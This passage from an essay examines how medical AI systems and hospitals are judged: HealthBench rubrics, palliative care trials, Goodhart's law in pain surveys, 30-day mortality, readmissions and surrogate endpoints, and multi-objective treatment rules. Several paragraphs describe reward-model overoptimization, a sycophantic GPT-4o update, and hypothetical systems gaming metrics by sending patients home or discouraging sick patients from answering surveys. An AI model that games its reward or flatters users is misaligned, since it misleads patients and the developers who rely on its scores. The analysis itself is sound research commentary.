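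The effect also depended heavily on the emails and texts. Even with them, more than 86% of high-risk visits had no recorded conversation. A later trial with 4,450 patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, added prompts for patients and found a marginal improvement over a comparison group that also received prompts.

### Whose judgement HealthBench rewards

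Language models give advice on almost anything, so their developers need a broader way to grade them. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics, or lists of what a good answer should or should not do. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model grades the answers.

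The points a rubric assigns can decide which answer scores higher. One doctor's rubric for the cancer patient's question about A, B and C might give 6 points for explaining that A offers the longest survival, 3 for describing what life under A would be like and 1 for asking what matters to her. An answer that only explains survival would score 60%, and one that does only the other two things would score 40%. If a second doctor swapped the 6 and the 1, the scores would become 10% and 90%, even if both doctors agreed about what each answer contained.

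Physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases, and agreement between them ranged from 55% to 75%. Only 2.4% of the variation came from some doctors being stricter than others, and 15.8% came from the criterion. The rest depended on the particular case.

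Disputes about the ends of medicine may not be the main cause of these disagreements. Doctors split on 28.0% of cases in which information was missing or the question was ambiguous. They split on only 13.4% of cases that involved real medical uncertainty, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). But these labels describe uncertainty, and a conflict between time and comfort can arise even when every fact is known. The doctors were also applying criteria that others had chosen, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same ones.

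Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of high-quality clinical evidence, and so risks entrenching regional biases and individual doctors' habits. Guidelines would help determine what works, but they would help less with assigning points in the cancer rubric, since no trial can show that candour about survival should earn 6 points.

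The successors give more doctors a say. *HealthBench Professional*, which tests answers to clinicians' own questions, has three or more physicians write and revise each rubric. Even so, *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that physicians' answers scored only 43.7% in OpenAI's results, against 59.0% for the company's ChatGPT for Clinicians. The software may give better answers, or the rubrics may reward a thoroughness that a doctor answering a colleague would think unnecessary. Scores also depend on the grading model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells such systems, found that their own system scored 62.7% with OpenAI's grading model and 65.9% with one of Google's.

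Other benchmarks have found similar limits to agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians agreed substantially but unevenly over 82,500 decisions. They tended to differ over plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used clinicians' rubrics to rank AI-written medical notes. The typical correlation between two clinicians' rankings was about 0.4, so they put roughly 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

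A company that trains its models on such rubrics makes these judgements the training objective, and the models may then learn to get high scores from the grader without giving better answers.

### When comfort and survival agree

Some treatments serve both ends. Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and distress. In 2010 Temel and colleagues published a randomized trial of starting it early in patients with lung cancer that had spread. One group received standard cancer care, with palliative care only on request. The other also saw a palliative care team every month, starting within eight weeks of diagnosis.

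The patients who received early palliative care had a better quality of life. *Integration of Specialized Palliative Care with Oncological Treatment* reports that they also had half the odds of receiving intravenous chemotherapy in their last two months of life, and a median survival of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 in the other group. A system rewarded for survival and a system rewarded for comfort would both have recommended early palliative care, so nobody would have needed a quality weight to choose it.

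The survival result deserves some caution. In *The need for a re-evaluation of best supportive care studies*, Currow, Foley and colleagues (2011) doubted that it was a fluke but asked for confirmation, noting that Temel and colleagues had not designed the trial mainly to measure survival. A later trial, ENABLE III, gives the result some support. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* reports that 63% of its patients who started palliative care soon after diagnosis were alive a year later, compared with 48% of those who started at least three months after that.

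In more recent trials, Temel's group takes the benefit to quality of life as established and tests ways to deliver it. *Highlights of ASCO 2024* describes one with 1,250 patients, in which video appointments worked as well as in-person visits. Another, with 507 patients, scheduled appointments only when a patient's treatment changed or after a hospital stay, which roughly halved the number of visits.

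These trials weaken the assumption that more comfort has to mean a shorter life, but the patient must still choose between A, B and C. Suppose early palliative care added a month of survival and 0.05 to the quality weight of every treatment. She would be better off whichever she chose, but A would still offer six months more than C at a much lower quality. The trials tested the effect of adding early palliative care, whereas she is choosing between treatments that could all include it.

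The list of options can matter as much as the objective. The AI Clinician could choose only doses of fluid and vasopressor. A cancer system that can choose only among drugs will never recommend a palliative care team, even if the team would help the patient by every measure its designers care about.

### How to find out how often the ends diverge

These systems differ too much for anyone to calculate from them how often the choice of end changes a patient's care. A good starting point is Tan and colleagues' method, which changes only the objective and keeps the data, the algorithm and the options the same. Researchers could then report the share of patients whose recommendation changes, and how much of each end those patients would gain or lose. Both figures are necessary, because a dispute that affects 30% of patients by a few days of life matters less than one that affects 3% by six months.

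The cases would have to be consecutive decisions from ordinary practice, because a sample of only hard cases, or only fractures and chest infections, would misrepresent the extent of the conflict. Researchers would also need regular reports from patients about their comfort and what they want, which the Pennsylvania trial did not collect. Without these reports, researchers could show that two systems recommend different treatments, but not which patients would have welcomed the difference.

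A simpler experiment would work for rubrics. Researchers could ask oncologists, palliative care doctors and patients to assign points to the same criteria, then use each group's points to rescore answers that models have already given. If the same model came first with every group's points, developers could stop worrying about who assigns them, at least when choosing between models.

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to two versions of one system that differed only in their objective, and measured survival, quality of life and whether care matched patients' goals. The trial would also show how often doctors overrule each version. If doctors usually corrected the recommendations that didn't suit their patients, the two groups of hospitals might provide much the same care.

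## What happens to measures of care when they become targets

Researchers in such a trial would record survival and quality of life, but nobody's income would depend on the results. Measures become less trustworthy once a hospital's payments or a program's reward depend on them. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Measuring with quality*, an article on person-centred care, quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building less-flawed metrics* credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first. Campbell saw people exploiting the numbers used to judge them, while Goodhart worried that economists' inferences fail when the rules change.

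A measure of care can fail because it tracks only part of what the care is meant to achieve. A hospital that pursues 90-day survival may neglect comfort without any dishonesty, because the measure doesn't include comfort. A measure can also fail because people change their behaviour to improve their results on it. For example, a hospital might turn away the patients most likely to die, and adding comfort to the measure would not stop this.

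*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about artificial agents, uses a finer division by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a very good score is partly luck. The hospital with the fewest deaths this year will probably do less well next year.
- In extremal Goodhart, the correlation holds over the usual range and breaks down outside it. Bringing a pain score down from 9 to 5 usually helps a patient, but keeping it at 0 may take dangerous amounts of sedation.
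- In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal.
- In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure.

The damage also depends on how hard someone optimises. Let a score be *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is the real benefit and *E* is error, both measured from their averages. If *G* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves with variances σ²(*G*) and σ²(*E*), the expected benefit at a score of *m* is

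*m* × σ²(*G*) ÷ (σ²(*G*) + σ²(*E*))

When the goal and the error have equal variances, half of any improvement in the score is real, however high the score goes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome can be much worse if the error has a long tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. The highest scores may then consist mostly of error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier proofs depend on how thick the error's tail is relative to the goal's. A hospital that compares ten ways of running a ward will seldom meet an enormous error, but a program that searches ten million treatment plans may well select a plan with one.

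### Pain as a vital sign

In 1996 James Campbell, the president of the American Pain Society, called pain "the fifth vital sign", after blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. According to *Pain prevalence in hospitalized patients at a tertiary academic medical center*, the campaign was meant to get doctors and nurses to listen to their patients. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes them as a well-intended response to widespread undertreatment, but based on a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are. Nurses now had to record pain as an objective sign, which is hard to reconcile with Cassell's account of pain.

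Medicare's standard hospital survey, HCAHPS, began on a voluntary basis in 2006, and its results have counted towards hospitals' incentive payments since 2012, according to *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction*. The survey's three questions about pain, listed in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, asked whether patients had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it.

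Many doctors believed these questions encouraged overprescribing. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* said everybody was trying to avoid a "not satisfied" on the pain question. Medicare officials disagreed. In a question-and-answer document published by the Quality Reporting Center (2016), they said the pain questions had a negligible effect on a hospital's total payment. Medicare dropped them from the payment formula that November anyway. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016) quotes Medicare's reason, which was to remove any financial pressure to overprescribe. In the same announcement, Medicare said there was no empirical evidence of such an effect.

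The evidence since then has mostly supported the officials. In 2017 Lee and colleagues compared patients' pain scores with the amount of opioids Michigan surgeons prescribed after operations. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* gives the average pain score as 69.5 in the lowest-prescribing fifth and 69.1 in the highest. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found no change in satisfaction after the researchers' hospital cut opioid prescribing, but only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the change.

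These studies test whether opioids raise scores, but the critics' complaint was that pressure to score well led doctors to prescribe more opioids. A doctor who wrongly believed that her hospital would lose money might still have prescribed more. The survey also asks about pain during the stay, but many of the prescriptions would have been for tablets to take at home. On balance, there is good evidence that clinicians felt pressure, but little evidence that the payment rule changed how much they prescribed. The rule also could not explain prescribing before the payments began. The 2001 standards are a more plausible cause, but they applied to accredited hospitals nationwide, which leaves few hospitals for comparison.

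A learning system would make a different mistake. It would stop recommending opioids to raise the score if the data showed they had no effect, but if they did raise it, the system would recommend them without weighing the risk of addiction as a doctor would, because patients receive the survey within six weeks of discharge and it has no questions about addiction.

### Satisfied patients and approving users

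Patient satisfaction is a common measure of how well a hospital cares for people, including those it cannot cure. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, summarizes a 2012 study by Fenton and colleagues in which the most satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department but more likely to be admitted to hospital. They also spent more on health care overall and on prescriptions, and had higher mortality.

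Doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests, drugs and admissions, some of which do harm. Or very ill people may see their doctors more often and come to think well of them, and an observational study can adjust only for the illness it records. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, a study of 10,157 American adults, complicates both explanations. Higher spending went with higher satisfaction, as Fenton and colleagues had found, but so did better physical and mental health. That makes it harder to believe that the satisfied patients were simply sicker, though people close to death may be an exception.

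Comparisons between hospitals look more favourable to satisfaction scores. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study by Tsai and colleagues of major operations such as bypass surgery and hip replacement. Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with high satisfaction scores, mostly because of lower spending on care after discharge and fewer readmissions. This is compatible with the findings of Fenton and colleagues. A hospital that explains the discharge plan clearly can make its patients happier and healthier, but one that pleases them with unnecessary treatment can get the same satisfaction score.

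None of these studies shows what happens when satisfaction becomes a target. Medicare's payment programme made it one, and Thomas, in *Study*, reports that a four-year evaluation at the University of Michigan found no noticeable effect on patients' experience, clinical processes or deaths. If the programme hardly changed satisfaction scores, it is hard to argue that it corrupted care through them.

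Developers of language models can apply far more pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the result in an artificial setting. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score went on rising. When the method was simply to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, the results fitted

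gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

The paper uses answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and the model will then write longer answers that are no better. In medicine, a proxy could learn to reward reassurance in the same way, because good doctors often leave their patients reassured. But a chatbot can reassure people without having examined anything. Models in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the paper warned that its results might not extend to models that could.

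In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept this tendency in check. It had made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. Using such ratings to train a clinical system would be risky, because the cancer patient might well give a thumbs-up to an answer implying that treatment A could cure her, months before she found out that it was wrong.

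### The thirtieth day after surgery

American payers and regulators often judge surgery by 30-day mortality, the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. Critics worry that surgical teams keep dying patients on life support until the 30 days have passed, and only then bring up palliative care.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in the records of more than 595,000 heart surgery admissions between 2005 and 2009. About 3.3% of the patients died in hospital. Health Data Management's *30-Day Mortality Spike After Heart Surgery ‘Potentially Troubling’* reports that deaths peaked on day six, as expected, because the healthier patients had gone home by then. Deaths also jumped at day 30, and Maxwell had no good medical explanation for this. He suggested that measuring survival at 30 days might be influencing when doctors and families decided to stop treatment.

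Two later studies found no such effect. Hua and colleagues studied bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, where the results are public, and found no rise in deaths just after day 30. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35 across 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 hospitals. They found no significant increase at any hospital.

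However, their test may have been unable to detect a rise in deaths after day 30. Qiu and colleagues describe comparing daily death rates in the two periods with a rank-based test. If they compared five rates with five, there were 252 ways to divide the ten rates into two groups, so the p-value could not fall below about 1 in 252, or 0.004, even if every later rate were higher than every earlier one. Because they were testing so many hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less, which no hospital could have reached. Their survival curve for all the hospitals together is better evidence, as it shows no sudden drop around day 30, but they judged it by eye. They also had no data on deaths after discharge or transfer, so a patient who moved to a hospice on day 31 and died there would not be counted as a death.

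The wording of the measure affects the incentive. A National Quality Forum (2015) memo acknowledges anecdotes about teams that wait for day 30 after an operation. It also includes an argument that waiting gains nothing if the measure counts every death before discharge. A death in the same hospital on day 31 then counts against the hospital as much as one on day 29.

Hospitals can improve the figure in other ways. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that some high-risk patients in New York were refused heart surgery after the state published each surgeon's death rate. In the United Kingdom, the share of deaths that hospitals recorded under palliative care rose sharply between 2006 and 2013. Recording a patient this way can raise a hospital's expected number of deaths and so make the actual number look better. Some of the increase may have come from better palliative care, which is hard to distinguish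 from a change in recording because both use the same code.

Even without manipulation, 30 days is too short a period to capture many of the deaths that surgery causes. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined seven kinds of cancer operation in a national Japanese database. Depending on the operation, the 30-day rate included only 39% to 53% of the deaths that resulted from surgery. Including 90% of them required counting deaths for 120 to 150 days after the operation.

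A system rewarded for survival at day 30 would score a death on day 31 the same as one ten years later. For a patient certain to die within two months, it would favor any treatment that kept her alive past day 30, and a conversation on day 20 about stopping treatment could only lower its score. The AI Clinician's reward for survival at 90 days has the same flaw with a later deadline. A developer can check for this more easily than a hospital regulator can, by changing the deadline and seeing whether the system's advice on the same case changes.

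### Readmissions and heart failure

In 2010 Congress created a programme to reduce readmissions, and from October 2012 Medicare fined hospitals where too many patients came back within 30 days. Heart failure was one of the first three conditions the programme covered. A readmission often means that something went wrong after discharge, but the rate also stays down when patients who need a bed don't get one, or when they die at home.

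Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, examined 4 million heart failure admissions among older Medicare patients. The unadjusted figures look bad for the programme:

| Heart failure | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days of discharge | 23.0% | 21.4% |
| Died in hospital | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 7.4% | 9.2% |

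Khera and colleagues then asked when deaths after discharge began to rise. They adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, fitted a trend line to the monthly rates, and allowed its slope to change when the programme was announced and again when the fines began. Deaths had been rising since 2007, well before the announcement, and neither change in slope was statistically significant. They concluded that there was no evidence the programme had increased deaths.

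That reading is reasonable, but the data are also consistent with a sizeable effect. Deaths after discharge were rising by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 afterwards. If the extra 0.006 was real, it would have added about 0.18 points over the 30 months before the fines began, or roughly 800 deaths a year at the average number of admissions. The margin of error runs from a small reduction to an increase of about 0.45 points, or 2,000 deaths a year. Deaths in hospital had been falling steadily, but the fall nearly stopped after the announcement, a significant change. The fall resumed once the fines began, which would be odd if the fines were to blame.

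Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues also found rising deaths among white patients with heart failure in data from 3,263 hospitals (*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, 2019). But they mainly asked whether Black patients had fared worse than white patients, and for heart failure the trends did not differ between the two groups. According to *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, researchers were still debating in 2023 whether efforts to reduce readmissions could make outcomes worse. They may never be able to settle the question from trends alone, because the programme applied to most hospitals at once.

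Hospitals had doctors who would admit a breathless patient whatever the fine. A program that advised emergency departments and was penalized only for readmissions would learn to send people home, and the patients who died there would count as successes. Its developer could instead reward each day that a patient spends alive and out of hospital, so that an early death would earn very little, but this reward would still count a miserable day at home the same as a good one.

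### When a tumour stops growing

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or she dies. It is a surrogate endpoint, a result researchers use in place of the one patients care about. Researchers can observe it sooner than overall survival, and a drug that delays tumour growth seems likely to help patients.

*Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* tested this assumption in ovarian cancer, with data on 11,029 patients from 17 trials. Patients whose cancers grew more slowly lived longer, with a high correlation, but across trials a drug's effect on progression was a poor predictor of its effect on survival. This is an example of causal Goodhart. A slow-growing cancer gives a patient more time before both progression and death, whatever drug she takes, so the correlation among patients is weak evidence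 of what the drug does.

The substitute works better in some cancers. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* pooled 60 trials in lung cancer that had not spread widely. For chemotherapy given around surgery, disease-free survival (the measure by which Watson ranked treatments) tracked overall survival well, with a squared correlation of 0.83 among individual patients. In *Early analysis of surrogate endpoints for metastatic melanoma*, progression-free survival correlated only weakly with overall survival, at 0.45, while the share of patients alive after one year correlated at 0.93. Part of the second correlation arises because overall survival includes survival at one year. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, conclude that researchers must validate the measure separately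 for each disease and each treatment.

*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the rule that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses for judging surrogates. A surrogate is reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for its correlation lies at or above 0.85, invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70, and uncertain otherwise. On the melanoma figures, progression-free survival would be uncertain (−0.12 to 0.78), and even one-year survival would just miss being reliable (0.84 to 0.96).

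Regulators have approved many drugs on weaker evidence than a direct measure of survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers 67 trials behind two decades of American approvals. In 28 of them the main result was a surrogate, and of these, seven showed a significant improvement in survival and five showed better quality of life. The other 39 trials measured survival directly and found a typical gain of 2.1 months, but only 12 reported better quality of life.

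These figures probably understate the benefits somewhat, because seven of the surrogate trials did not assess quality of life. A trial can also fail to detect a real gain in survival if patients in the comparison group take the new drug after their own cancer has grown. Still, a patient who hears that a drug "works" could reasonably assume that it will help her live longer or feel better, and for many of these drugs nobody had shown either benefit.

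Suppose the cancer patient could also have a fourth treatment, D, which keeps her tumour stable for 7 months, while C does so for only 3. She would live for 8 months with either treatment, but at a quality weight of 0.50 with D instead of 0.85 with C. A system rewarded for progression-free survival will recommend D over C, although D makes her feel worse and doesn't extend her life. Developers will be tempted to use this reward because scans provide data on progression within weeks, while survival data can take years.

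### Asking patients about their symptoms

The pain questions in HCAHPS made people distrust measures of suffering, but doctors miss up to half of the symptoms of patients with advanced cancer. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, Basch and colleagues randomly assigned 766 patients who were starting chemotherapy for cancers that had spread either to report 12 common symptoms through a website or to receive usual care. The website emailed a nurse when a symptom was severe or getting worse. Nurses acted on 77% of these alerts, for example by giving advice, medication or a referral.

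*Remote Oncology Care* found that quality of life improved for 34% of the patients who reported symptoms and 18% of the others. The patients who reported symptoms also made fewer emergency visits and could tolerate chemotherapy for longer, an average of 8.2 months against 6.3. *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* (Basch, Deal and colleagues, 2017) then reported median survival of 31.2 months against 26.0, a gain that few cancer drugs match. But the trial took place at one specialist centre, and its original design did not include the survival analysis.

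PRO-TECT, a larger trial, did not confirm the survival benefit. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, randomly assigned 52 cancer practices with 1,191 patients. The two groups had almost identical survival (hazard ratio 0.99). The other benefits held up:

| Result | Weekly symptom reports | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
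| Median months before physical function declined | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Median months before symptoms worsened | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Median months before quality of life declined | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Average emergency visits in a year | 1.02 | 1.30 |

Patients knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they rated their own health but is less likely to explain the drop in emergency visits. Like early palliative care, symptom reporting seems to improve patients' remaining months without shortening their lives.

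Both kinds of questionnaire ask patients how they feel, so the difference in results must come from what people do with the answers. HCAHPS goes to a sample of patients after they leave the hospital, and their answers affect its income. In the trials, a patient's answers went to a nurse who could help her that week, and nobody earned more if she reported less pain, so she had good reason to be honest. Patients completed 91.5% of the weekly surveys.

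A developer could undo this by rewarding a system for lower symptom scores. The system might learn to survey patients in the morning, if they feel better then, or to make the survey so tedious that the sickest patients stop answering and are recorded as having no symptoms.

### Which measures have held up

Overall survival has proved the most reliable measure of longer life, provided researchers follow patients for long enough and count all of them. It takes a long time to measure and does not capture comfort, but it is hard to fake. Patients' reports of their symptoms have proved reliable as a guide to their own care, but not yet as a basis for payment. Surrogates such as disease-free survival can be trusted in the cancers and treatments for which trials have validated them. Satisfaction scores and counts that stop at a fixed date look weakest as targets, although the evidence that they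 have worsened care is weaker than their critics often suggest.

Giving up targets would have drawbacks too. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on waiting times in New Zealand's emergency departments, points out that the studies that exposed gaming also found real improvements. In *Care that Matters*, Saver, Martin and colleagues (2015) would keep financial incentives but demand better evidence for the measures behind them, because many of these measures track intermediate results such as risk factors. *When Metrics Replace Values* recommends using several outcomes together, changing which ones carry rewards, and giving every measure tied to payment a date for review or retirement.

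Software makes some of this easier, because a developer can retrain a model much sooner than a hospital can replace a measure, which may take years. She can also train on one measure and keep another back as a check, as *medR* did with mortality. For a cancer system, she might train on symptom reports and watch emergency visits, survival and the share of patients who still answer the survey. If reported symptoms keep improving while the other figures get worse, she has optimised too far and should go back to an earlier version. The check will become less reliable, though, if she tries hundreds of versions and keeps whichever does best on it, because she will then be optimising for that measure as well.

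## Whether a single objective can serve incompatible ends

A developer who trains a system on symptom reports and checks survival separately will eventually get a version that improves one and worsens the other. Even if both measures are accurate, she still has to decide whether to keep it. Developers usually combine the two goals into one number. This sometimes works, but it can also rule out an option that a patient would have good reason to choose.

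### Adding comfort to time

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

value = quality weight + *w* × months

Here *w* is the trade-off weight, in quality per month. The values are 0.50 + 14*w* for A, 0.70 + 11*w* for B and 0.85 + 8*w* for C, so A is best when *w* is above about 0.067, B when it is between 0.05 and about 0.067, and C when it is below 0.05. These turning points match those in the patient's own ranking, where she would give up 1.5 or 2 months for 0.1 of quality. A developer can therefore make any of the three treatments rank first by choosing *w*.

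That changes if B is slightly less comfortable. At a quality weight of 0.65, B beats A only when *w* is below 0.05, and beats C only when *w* is above 0.067. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so B is never selected, even though it offers three more months than C and more comfort than A. B is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other option is at least as good on every end and better on at least one.

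Plotting quality against months makes the reason clearer. A straight line from A to C passes through 0.675 at 11 months. B lies above the line if its quality is 0.70 and below it if its quality is 0.65, and a weighted sum never selects a point below the line. Tossing a coin between A and C would also give an average of 11 months and 0.675, which matches B on time and beats it on quality if B is at 0.65. In that case, a hospital that cares only about averages over many patients could reasonably drop B and give half of them A and half C. But the cancer patient will have only one of those outcomes, so the average doesn't help her if she wants to avoid both a long, uncomfortable decline and a death at eight months.

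Other single objectives can still select B. Multiplying months by quality, as the QALY does, gives B 7.15 even at the lower weight, ahead of A and C. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) relies on the general result that every Pareto-efficient option is best under some rule that combines the ends. The problem therefore comes from adding the ends together, and a single objective can in principle select any efficient option. However, the result guarantees a suitable formula for each of A, B and C, so it gives no reason to prefer one formula to another.

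### Rules that do not add

Developers can also avoid sums altogether. The table applies several rules to the cancer case.

| Rule | Choice if B's quality is 0.70 | Choice if it is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.04 | C | C |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.06 | B | A |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.08 | A | A |
| Comfort first, time only to break ties | C | C |
| Time first, comfort only to break ties | A | A |
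| Quality of at least 0.60, then the longest life | B | B |
| At least 10 months, then the most comfort | B | B |
| Every Pareto-efficient option | A, B and C | A, B and C |

Strict priority, the lexical order Pellegrino used for the components of a patient's good, needs no exchange rate between ends. But if length of life comes first, one extra day outweighs any amount of suffering. Strict priority works better for ends that a treatment either satisfies or violates, such as respect for the patient's faith, than for ends like survival, where it is always possible to want more.

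Floors are closer to the way many people talk. A patient might say that she wants to be well enough to enjoy her family's company and, given that, to live as long as possible. Floors also select the moderate option, which no weighted sum can do. But they make tiny differences decisive. If the floor moves from 0.60 to 0.66, option B, at 0.65, falls short by 0.01 and the recommendation becomes C. The patient then loses three months, even though few quality weights are accurate to 0.01.

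A constraint limits how much harm a system may risk while pursuing another goal. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for diseases such as type 2 diabetes, in which more aggressive treatment tends to bring both greater benefit and a higher risk of acute adverse events. The method looks for the sequence of treatments with the most benefit while keeping the risk at each stage within a preset limit. Risks accumulate across stages, so a 5% limit at each of three stages permits a total risk of about 14% if the risks are independent. But a limit on the total alone would let the system take all the risk at one stage.

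Constraints contain a trade-off too. With a 5% limit on risk, a 4.9% risk carries no penalty, while a 5.1% risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit.

The developer could instead have the system return every Pareto-efficient option and leave the choice to a person. This doesn't narrow the cancer patient's choice, because all three treatments are efficient, but it could shorten a longer list. Lizotte and Laber point out that this filtering can remove a useful option and keep a poor one. Suppose treatment E offers 10.9 months at 0.69. The system discards it because B is better on both measures, even if the patient is allergic to B. Suppose treatment F offers 14.1 months at 0.20. The system keeps it because it offers three more days than A.

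Lizotte and Laber therefore ask how large a difference must be to matter in practice. They call an option practically dominated if another is meaningfully better on at least one end and not meaningfully worse on any. With thresholds of half a month and 0.05, this rule removes F and keeps E. However, adding a treatment to the list can eliminate another and leave the patient with fewer choices than before. They avoid this with a more cautious rule that keeps options like F but attaches a warning.

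### Treatment policies with several rewards

Computer scientists have studied this problem for sequences of treatments, where each decision affects the next. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* distinguishes situations in which reducing several objectives to one is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. An early medical example is *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012). They observed that data alone cannot determine the right quantity to optimize, and that asking patients for exact weights on the objectives is slow and unreliable. Their algorithm therefore works out the best policy for every possible weighting and reports, for each drug, the range of weights that makes it the best choice.

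Their poster for an earlier version, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, gives an example of what a doctor might then tell a patient: a certain drug suits anyone willing to accept up to 7 points less symptom relief in order to function 1 point better.

They tested the method on data from CATIE, an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia with 1,460 patients. Most patients started on one of five drugs, assigned at random, and could later switch to another. The rewards were control of symptoms and avoidance of weight gain, a serious side effect of many of these drugs. The results were fairly simple:

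- At the start of treatment, olanzapine was best for someone who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone for someone who cared only about weight.
- Among patients who had given up their first drug because of side effects, risperidone was best for intermediate weights.
- Among those whose first drug had not worked, clozapine was best unless they cared a great deal about weight.

Clozapine is much more toxic than the other drugs, and doctors usually keep it as a last resort. Weight gain was the only side effect in the reward, so a patient who wanted to avoid clozapine's other risks could not express that preference by changing how the reward was weighted. Covering every balance between two ends does not account for an end left out of the reward.

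Lizotte and colleagues then added quality of life as a third reward. Once they fixed how much body weight mattered, the recommended drug usually stayed the same however they divided the remaining priority between symptoms and quality of life. They suspected this was because patients whose symptoms are under control also live better. The only serious conflict in this trial was between controlling body weight and the other two goals.

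They also warned about units. When they multiplied the body-weight reward by 50, two of the three drugs were best only within a tiny range at one end of the scale, although the drugs and their order were unchanged. The same could happen in the cancer case. If a designer gave the patient a slider for *w* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, it would show C at 0 and A at every other setting, so she would never learn that B could be best. If the designer counted survival in years, B would be best between 0.6 and 0.8, and the slider would show it at 0.7.

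The 2012 analysis did not correct for missing data or estimate how uncertain its recommendations were. It also assumed that patients weigh rewards by a fixed sum and never change their minds, although taking a drug for a few months may well change how much someone minds its side effects. Lizotte and Laber dropped both assumptions and applied several versions of their method to the same trial:

| Method | Average number of drugs recommended, out of five |
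|---|---|
| Weighted sums, fixed preferences | 2.26 |
| Pareto-efficient drugs, changing preferences | 4.14 |
| The same, ignoring trivial differences and removing bad trade-offs | 4.30 |
| Only drugs that stay good whichever recommended drug the patient takes next | 2.56 |

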